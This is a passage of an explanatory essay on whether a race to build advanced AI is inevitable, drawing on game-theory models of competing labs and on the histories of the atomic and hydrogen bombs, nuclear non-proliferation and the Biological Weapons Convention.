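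In the middle range, each firm can keep its rival to a slow pace by threatening to race forever if the rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works without a court or regulator, so competition by itself does not make restraint impossible, even for firms that care only about profit. The threat fails if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because the leader then prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

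The threat also works badly if firms can hide what they are doing. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm that cheated could build a lead before its rival noticed. Unless the danger is high, pacing survives only if rivals detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to speed up detection.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increased the danger. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns about a rival can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. When firms can respond to each other, they can use the same information to catch cheats. AI companies do respond to each other, so openness about capabilities is probably helpful overall, though it might still frighten a company that discovers it is behind.

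*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on the United States and China, instead finds that repeated interaction strengthens the incentive to compete, as do the prospect of new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in which firms race even if the shared catastrophe would be existential, because the winner gains a decisive advantage. It also warns that when firms check each other's research, the race slows during development but the final stage becomes less stable.

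Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can win outright. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind keeps earning profits and can catch up, so it can still punish a rival that breaks an informal truce. If the first to build advanced AI could permanently prevent others from competing, the loser could no longer do this. People who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, tend to expect a win of that kind, so they have the most reason to worry about the race and to doubt that an informal truce would hold.

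An enforceable rule doesn't need to be harsh to work. In the invented example, the prize is 100 but racing is worth only an extra 9, so a penalty of 10 would stop it if every racer were caught. If an inspector caught only one racer in four, the penalty would have to exceed 36.

A single company achieves much less by restraining itself alone. Gan models three labs in the period after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each lab spends half its computing power on making AI more capable. If one lab cuts that share to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three labs.

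The Harris School of Public Policy article reports a more hopeful result, that one company's convincing commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well and can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough, they speed up when one lab pulls back slightly.

Shared ownership removes the reason to race. Somebody who owned both of the invented firms would make 75 if both paced and 25 if one raced, and would lose 25 if both raced. Gan calculates that under a rule that maximised the three labs' joint profits, roughly as a single owner would, the period of rapid progress would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

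The labs' separate incentives explain the gap. A single owner would delay another month if that cut cumulative hazard, Gan's running total of the danger, by just 0.0025. Three racing labs would need a cut of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 reflects the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.005 is added because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to take the prize from the others. If every lab published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and in theory the labs would slow down as much as a single owner would. In practice, publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

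Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the 69 months is not a literal estimate. The labs' payoffs also leave out what they earn from customers in the meantime and what the public gains from better AI. The only penalty for waiting is a discount rate of 3% a year, so an ideal pace close to a halt is unsurprising. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer would consider a month's delay far more harmful than that rate implies. Shared ownership would also put enormous power in one set of hands, and these calculations do not include that danger.

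### Is capitalism the cause?

None of these models assumes that the competitors have shareholders, but many people blame the AI race on capitalism. The argument has a long history. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx held that competition forces capitalists to act as they do. A mill owner who shortened the working day out of kindness would lose business to a rival mill, so the length of the day had little to do with whether owners were kind.

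Workers were in the same position. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, spoke to men working more than ten hours a day in the Lancashire mills. Marx reports that most told him they would much rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would take their places at once if they refused the longer hours.

Parliament's response is an early example of an enforceable rule in a competitive industry. The Ten Hours' Act, which took full effect in May 1848, limited the working day of women and young people. Mill owners got round it by employing these workers in relays over a fifteen-hour day, so that no inspector could tell how long anyone had worked. They told the inspectors that this was the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under the Act. Horner brought ten prosecutions, but the magistrates, many of whom owned mills, supported him in only one. At Stockport, an inspector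 refused to let Eskrigge, a cotton spinner and magistrate, use a relay scheme. Eskrigge then helped to acquit another spinner of using an identical scheme, and afterwards introduced it in his own mill.

In February 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of the law made the ban on relays meaningless. Workers held threatening meetings, and even some owners complained that the law now differed between Yorkshire and Lancashire. That August a new Act allowed women and young people to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with meals at the same time for all. It gave the owners an extra half hour of work on most days, but it ended the relays, since anybody could see whether a mill was keeping its women at work after six.

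Marx credited the factory laws to a long class struggle rather than to the good sense of employers. That fits the record well, and it gives reason to doubt that AI companies will welcome regulation. But some mill owners wanted the same law for everybody, and so do some heads of AI companies. The Harris School of Public Policy article points out that an executive can sincerely ask for rules while investing billions in the race, because common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The mills also remained capitalist after 1850. Competition made it costly for any one owner to shorten the working day, but Parliament had authority over all the owners and could shorten it for everyone.

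Accelerationists, who want technological change to go faster, agree with much of Marx's diagnosis but draw a different lesson. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land used the word "technocapital" for markets and machines developing together as a single process that people serve but cannot direct. In the 2020s the effective accelerationists, many of them in Silicon Valley, enthusiastically adopted the word. The investor Marc Andreessen praised a "techno-capital machine" in a 2023 manifesto.

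Profits and investment pay for chips, which companies use to train better models, and better models attract more money. This feedback helps explain why AI has advanced so fast and why, in 2026, investors make it harder for any company to slow down. But anyone who says that nobody can direct this process is assuming that advanced AI is inevitable, without arguing for it. Mill owners also had machines, markets and a great deal of money, and a change in the law still required them to send their workers home at six.

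Communist states raced too, which is the usual reply to people who blame capitalism. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built atomic and hydrogen bombs and ran a vast secret biological weapons programme. It may have been responding partly to capitalist enemies, but that would still mean a state can race without a profit motive if it has a rival to fear. Even under a single world government, research institutes might compete for budgets and prestige, though somebody would have the authority to stop them.

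Rivalry is therefore the more basic cause. It can produce a race without capitalism, and a capitalist who owned all the competing firms would have much less reason to hurry. But capitalism affects how severe the race is. It offers enormous private rewards for arriving first, and it lets companies leave other people to bear most of the harm from a disaster. In the invented example, both make it harder to reach the point where racing is no longer worthwhile.

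Gan tries to measure how much of the extra risk from racing comes from the commercial prize and how much comes from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. The prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk on average if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and about 44% if the chance is 25%. These shares depend heavily on an assumed racing speed. They suggest that the commercial prize matters a lot, but that rivals would take too much risk even without it.

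Replacing companies with governments might even make the race worse, because there may be more of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity between governments. The head of one American AI company would presumably rather see another succeed than see a disaster, whereas hostile governments may regard a rival's victory as hardly better than a disaster. Nationalising the laboratories would end the contest between companies inside a country, and a law that bound them all could too, but neither would end a contest with another country.

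## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

People who think advanced AI is inevitable cite the atomic bomb more often than any other technology, and it is the main example in the Mechanize founders' essay. They argue that the bomb could decide a war, so no country could risk letting an enemy have it first, and that once physicists knew uranium atoms could split, somebody was going to build one. The history supports part of this argument, but a secrecy pact nearly succeeded, Germany had given up on building a bomb, and many countries that could have built one never did.

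### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. If each fission releases enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, the process can spread through the uranium in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about chain reactions in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin split uranium. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what he did about it. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

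News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission releases about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then outvoted Fermi in favor of delaying publication, and Fermi asked the journal to wait.

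At the end of March, Szilard's group proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to prove who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan could work. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

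Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team feared losing the credit, and the money for nuclear power research, if rivals published first. It also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented secrecy pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. Then an American news release wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had beaten the French to their discovery. On 7 April Joliot cabled that the team would publish, and its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5) appeared on 22 April.

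The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists alerted their government in two letters, and a British physicist decided to do the same. Publication thus helped start the German research that Szilard had feared.

In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Weart paraphrases the French reply to Szilard as "Everybody is going to know it pretty soon anyway." This early version of the inevitability claim was partly mistaken. The French thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding back its papers. Somebody else would have counted the neutrons eventually, but war was only five months away, so even a short delay might have mattered.

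A year later, American physicists did manage to keep secrets. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but kept the result secret after a senior colleague at Columbia asked too. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the material in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, without government help.

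By then Germany was defeating France, so the danger was much harder to dismiss. The physicists also had to persuade journals and laboratories in only one country, and Breit offered to have papers published later with their original dates. Their secrecy probably hindered the Germans, but it did not stop anyone from working on a bomb. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals and warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

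### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germans had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be two years ahead.

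The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports the historian Mark Walker's explanation that Nazi officials and German scientists expected to win the war quickly and did not think a bomb could be ready in time. The scientists were not secretly trying to keep the bomb from Hitler.

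Germany and the United States knew much the same physics and had equally strong military reasons to want a bomb, but in 1942 only the United States decided to build one. This counts against the idea that a technology arrives as soon as the science allows it. It doesn't show that Germany exercised restraint, since its leaders would presumably have built a bomb if they had thought they could finish it in time.

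The Allies could not see any of this, so they sent the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, into Europe behind their armies. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The Manhattan Project had spent nearly two years racing a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, but after November 1944 it was much harder to justify the project on those grounds. Work still continued at full speed. The first test took place in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and by then the target was Japan.

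### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. *Leaving the Bomb Project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, the Soviets were America's allies, and thousands of their soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front. When it became clear late in the year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

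Security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved most of it, because the agents had invented conversations on dates that he could check. The head of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren (2005) calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once Germany was no longer competing to build the bomb.

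Rotblat had expected others to leave too, since many had joined only because of Germany. They most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

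These are one man's recollections, written forty years later, and those who stayed might have described themselves more kindly. But the list notably does not include the argument that somebody else would have done the work anyway, which would have been true of most of them. Rotblat's departure had no obvious effect on the bomb, and the order to keep quiet made it less likely that anyone would follow him. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. But he wrote that he could not be sure he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

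### Two warnings and the Baruch Plan

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. They warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to control the new weapon. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. A panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

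In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition passed through two intermediaries to Groves, who did not forward it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. A few physicists could choose whether to publish in 1939, but by 1945 the government owned the laboratories and the bomb and could ignore them.

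The American government then tried to prevent the arms race that the Franck Report had predicted. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material. The authority would also carry out inspections, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

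The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs in return for a promise they could not yet check. A United Nations commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets.

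A more generous offer might also have failed. Stalin was already building a bomb, with the help of spies at Los Alamos, and had little reason to stop. The episode is good evidence that hostile states find it very hard to agree to give up a decisive weapon when neither can check on the other. But it was one attempt, made less than a year after a world war, when nobody had experience with nuclear inspection.

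### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the United States did. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had predicted that it would take the Soviets four or five years, but the news still shocked almost everyone in Washington. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) describes the secret argument that followed. Most officials wanted more atomic bombs. Teller and several allies wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in heavy hydrogen and could be a thousand times as powerful. In 1945 Teller had told Fermi that if such a weapon was possible, they could only delay it by some years.

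The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members who met in October 1949, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed it. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But it warned that the bomb's power would have no inherent limit, because designers could keep adding cheap fuel, and that using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale.

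Six members of the committee, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They argued that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its atomic bombs. In the same report, the committee recommended making more material for atomic bombs and adapting them for battlefield use, so it did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

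Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviets were certain to build one eventually, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. Truman agreed and ordered a major programme in January 1950. In November 1952 the United States set off a ten-megaton explosion, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviets tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

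York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
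| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the alternative York thought most probable, the Soviets take longer to find a much better design because no American test has shown them that one exists. York argued that the United States would have been safe even in the worst case, because it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs and a 500-kiloton fission bomb, about thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

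York wrote before the Soviet archives opened, and nobody can test these dates. They also suggest only a delay. Both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, so American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviets. York thought a delay might have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, agree to limit the weapon, but he thought the chance was well below even. The case for restraint was that it would have done the United States little harm and might have achieved a great deal.

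In 1954 the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. He testified that the 1949 design for the hydrogen bomb had been so unconvincing that people could argue against building it, but that the design Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 was too "technically sweet" to argue with. He said that scientists go ahead with such a thing and argue about what to do with it only after it works, as they had with the atomic bomb.

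People often quote this remark as proof that scientists cannot resist a discovery. It may explain why opposition among physicists faded, but it does not explain Truman's decision, which came a year before the design Oppenheimer called sweet existed. The government paid for the work that led to that design. Oppenheimer was also under pressure to explain a change of mind. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that when a lawyer asked whether the 1949 advice opposed only a crash programme, he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

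### The spread that did not happen

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that without a test ban ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Realtime1960s, a digest of the decade's news. By 1975 at most seven had them, counting India, which had exploded one device, and Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Nine have them today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

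Kennedy was arguing for a treaty and had a reason to choose alarming numbers. He got part of what he wanted that August, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. But several countries did consider building a bomb, and Sweden came close to being able to build one.

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. It had its own uranium, advanced industry and a powerful potential enemy across the Baltic, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for a Swedish bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. The government postponed a decision and allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack, a limit that scientists interpreted loosely. Military leaders began to worry that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces,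 and many Swedes expected American help in a war even though their country was neutral. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and shut down the programme over the next few years.

Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. Members declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to check that none is missing. They track the material because enriching uranium or making plutonium is the hardest part of building a bomb and usually requires large plants.

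Inspectors can miss what a country does not declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Alliances gave countries another reason not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American ones, and in the 1970s the United States used its influence as a protector to make South Korea and Taiwan stop work towards a bomb. It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons and how much the alliances did. The treaty seems to have worked best for countries that had some other way to feel safe. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and each faced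 enemies without an ally it fully trusted.

### Arms control in 2026

These arrangements are now under strain. SIPRI estimates that the world has 12,187 warheads and expects the total to start rising after decades of decline. All nine nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, and China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding fastest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises President Trump for turning down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement.

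On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set no limits and no steps towards limits. Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons but that deep cuts were "a hard thing to do for me".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in trouble too. Its review conference in May ended without an agreement for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and says that it cannot discuss inspections while under threat of attack. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026),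 the UN nuclear agency cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

In November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of whether Iran should leave the treaty, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Confidence in American protection is also weakening. SIPRI reports that Germany and other European countries want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. One of its researchers told DW that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since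 Russia invaded Ukraine and the two countries joined NATO.

### Preventing the first bomb and preventing the tenth

The limited spread of nuclear weapons over more than half a century is strong evidence that not every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so, although the number of nuclear states could rise in the next few years. Countries with serious military reasons to want the bomb gave it up, usually because they had a substitute and could see whether their neighbours were cheating.

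The bomb's early history is better evidence for the inevitability claim. Scientists could not stop the first atomic bomb, and governments could not agree to prevent a Soviet one. But part of the pressure to build the first bomb came from a false belief that Germany was close to having one, and better intelligence in 1943 could have removed that reason for hurrying. Even so, the project probably would not have slowed down, since work continued after Goudsmit found that Germany had no bomb.

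Limiting the spread of the bomb was also easier in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting it and neither had to give up its own. This is somewhat encouraging for people who mainly fear that advanced AI will spread too widely, but much less so for people who fear the first such system, because the nuclear powers agreed to restrain others only after they had built the weapon themselves.

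## Biological weapons

Biological weapons use germs or natural poisons to kill or sicken people. The United States gave up its own arsenal without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union then signed a treaty banning such weapons but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Why the United States stopped

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, when it had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Army had seven agents in its stockpile by the late 1960s and kept filled bomblets and spray tanks in refrigerated bunkers in Arkansas.

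Nixon had ordered a review that spring, the first in over 15 years. He complained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that the lack of reviews had left policy unclear. Every relevant agency took part, and after six months they concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The effect of germs depends on the weather, and they take days to make anyone ill, so a commander cannot count on them in a battle. A contagious disease may also spread back to the country that released it. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and Nixon reportedly told the speechwriter William Safire that it would respond with them if anybody used germs against it.

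The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had another argument. When he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory, in 1963, an officer told him that germs would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop. The United States already had an expensive weapon that few countries could afford, and it should not show everyone else how to make a cheap one. Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and sent the government his views. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper that circulated privately two months before the decision, and another, from January 1970, on what to do about toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins that February.

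The public was also turning against these weapons. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition that Meselson helped organise, asking President Johnson to review the country's policy. The next year thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas testing ground in Utah. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. These scandals mostly concerned chemicals, but Nixon kept most of the chemical arsenal and gave up biological weapons, which mattered less to the military.

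The Pentagon made the usual argument for racing. According to Time's *Defense*, it insisted that the United States had to develop biological weapons to match the Soviets, but Nixon rebuffed the generals. They were right that the Soviet Union would continue its program, but the review had found little reason to think that Soviet biological weapons meant the United States needed its own.

### A ban without inspectors

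In his formal order, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Nixon also told officials to support the aims of a treaty that Britain had proposed that August. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

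Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. They must also destroy any they already have or put them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned using germs in war.

The convention defines what it forbids by purpose. A company may grow a germ to make a vaccine but not a weapon, and a government may study a disease to protect its own soldiers but not to attack another country's. This wording covers organisms nobody had discovered or made in 1972, but anyone checking compliance has to judge what a laboratory is for. Nixon's order allowed research into the offensive side of biological weapons where defence required it, and outsiders would struggle to tell such research from a weapons programme.

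This is partly why the convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. American and British officials also doubted that inspections would work, because a factory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. The British had proposed that the United Nations investigate any alleged use of the weapons, but negotiators dropped the proposal. A member that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

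The United States accepted these terms because it was already destroying its stocks and so was giving up little. Even a weak promise from the Soviets was better than none.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it greatly expanded this work around the time it signed the convention. Leading Soviet biologists had told the government that new discoveries in genetics would make better weapons possible. Their argument also brought funding to a science that had suffered badly under Stalin. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that posed as an ordinary drug manufacturer. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s.

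Defectors later said that many people in the programme assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but they had no way to check. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA officers had kept a few grams of toxin in defiance of Nixon's order, which probably reinforced the suspicion. As with the German atomic bomb, a false belief about a rival seems to have kept people working on a weapon, but in this case an inspection system might have corrected it.

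In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Farm animals had died further along the same line, and the pattern showed that the anthrax had spread through the air. Independent scientists took more than a decade to establish this, even though dozens of people had died in a large city and the United States had suspected an accident from early on.

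The secret came out mainly because insiders disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and Americans pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years because the three countries could not agree on access to military laboratories.

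Russia has still not given a full account of the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to the State Department (2025). In its annual declarations to other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. It has also made disclosing information about the Soviet programme a crime. The State Department believes Russia absorbed the programme and never dismantled it.

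### Did the ban fail?

The convention failed completely if its purpose was to stop a great power determined to cheat. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official papers, and it broke the treaty for as long as it was a member. Iraq signed in 1972 and made biological weapons in the 1980s. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than any arms treaty gives, but until 1995 Iraq still denied having made the weapons.

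The State Department thinks that Russia has an offensive programme today. It also accuses North Korea of running one, which it calls "dedicated" and "national-level", according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). It is less sure about Iran. It says Iran has not given up the intention to do offensive research, but it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. These are one government's judgements of its adversaries, and its public report contains little of the underlying evidence. The accused governments deny the accusations, but the Soviet case is a good reason not to dismiss them on that basis alone.

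Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, gives the more favourable reading in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many people feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and Guthrie counts it as an "underlying success" that they have not. He gives the convention much of the credit. Nearly 190 countries have joined it. Historians know of no large-scale use of biological weapons in war since Japan attacked Chinese cities with them in the Second World War.

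No government claims a right to have biological weapons, whereas countries with nuclear weapons show off their missiles in parades. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry accused Ukraine of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in laboratories that the United States had funded. The accusation is poor evidence about the laboratories, but it shows that even Russia, a suspected violator, finds the ban worth invoking. The ban also makes the weapons less useful to a country that cheats, because it cannot openly threaten an enemy with something it denies having.

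It is hard to judge how much credit the convention deserves, because most countries may have avoided biological weapons for the same reasons Nixon did. Giving up a weapon that few armies want is less impressive than Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. The favourable reading still seems more accurate for most countries, but the unfavourable one seems more accurate for the Soviet Union and Russia.

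The United States stopped its biological weapons programme while the Soviet Union rapidly expanded its own, and after more than half a century it is hard to name anything the United States lost. It didn't restart its programme even when it learned how large the Soviet one had been. The usual argument for inevitability is that a country must go ahead because its rival will anyway. In this case the rival did go ahead, but the United States did not have to follow. It was also lucky that the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war.

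### Half a century of talks

Members began negotiating a system of declarations and inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. Little replaced it until 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and consider verification again.

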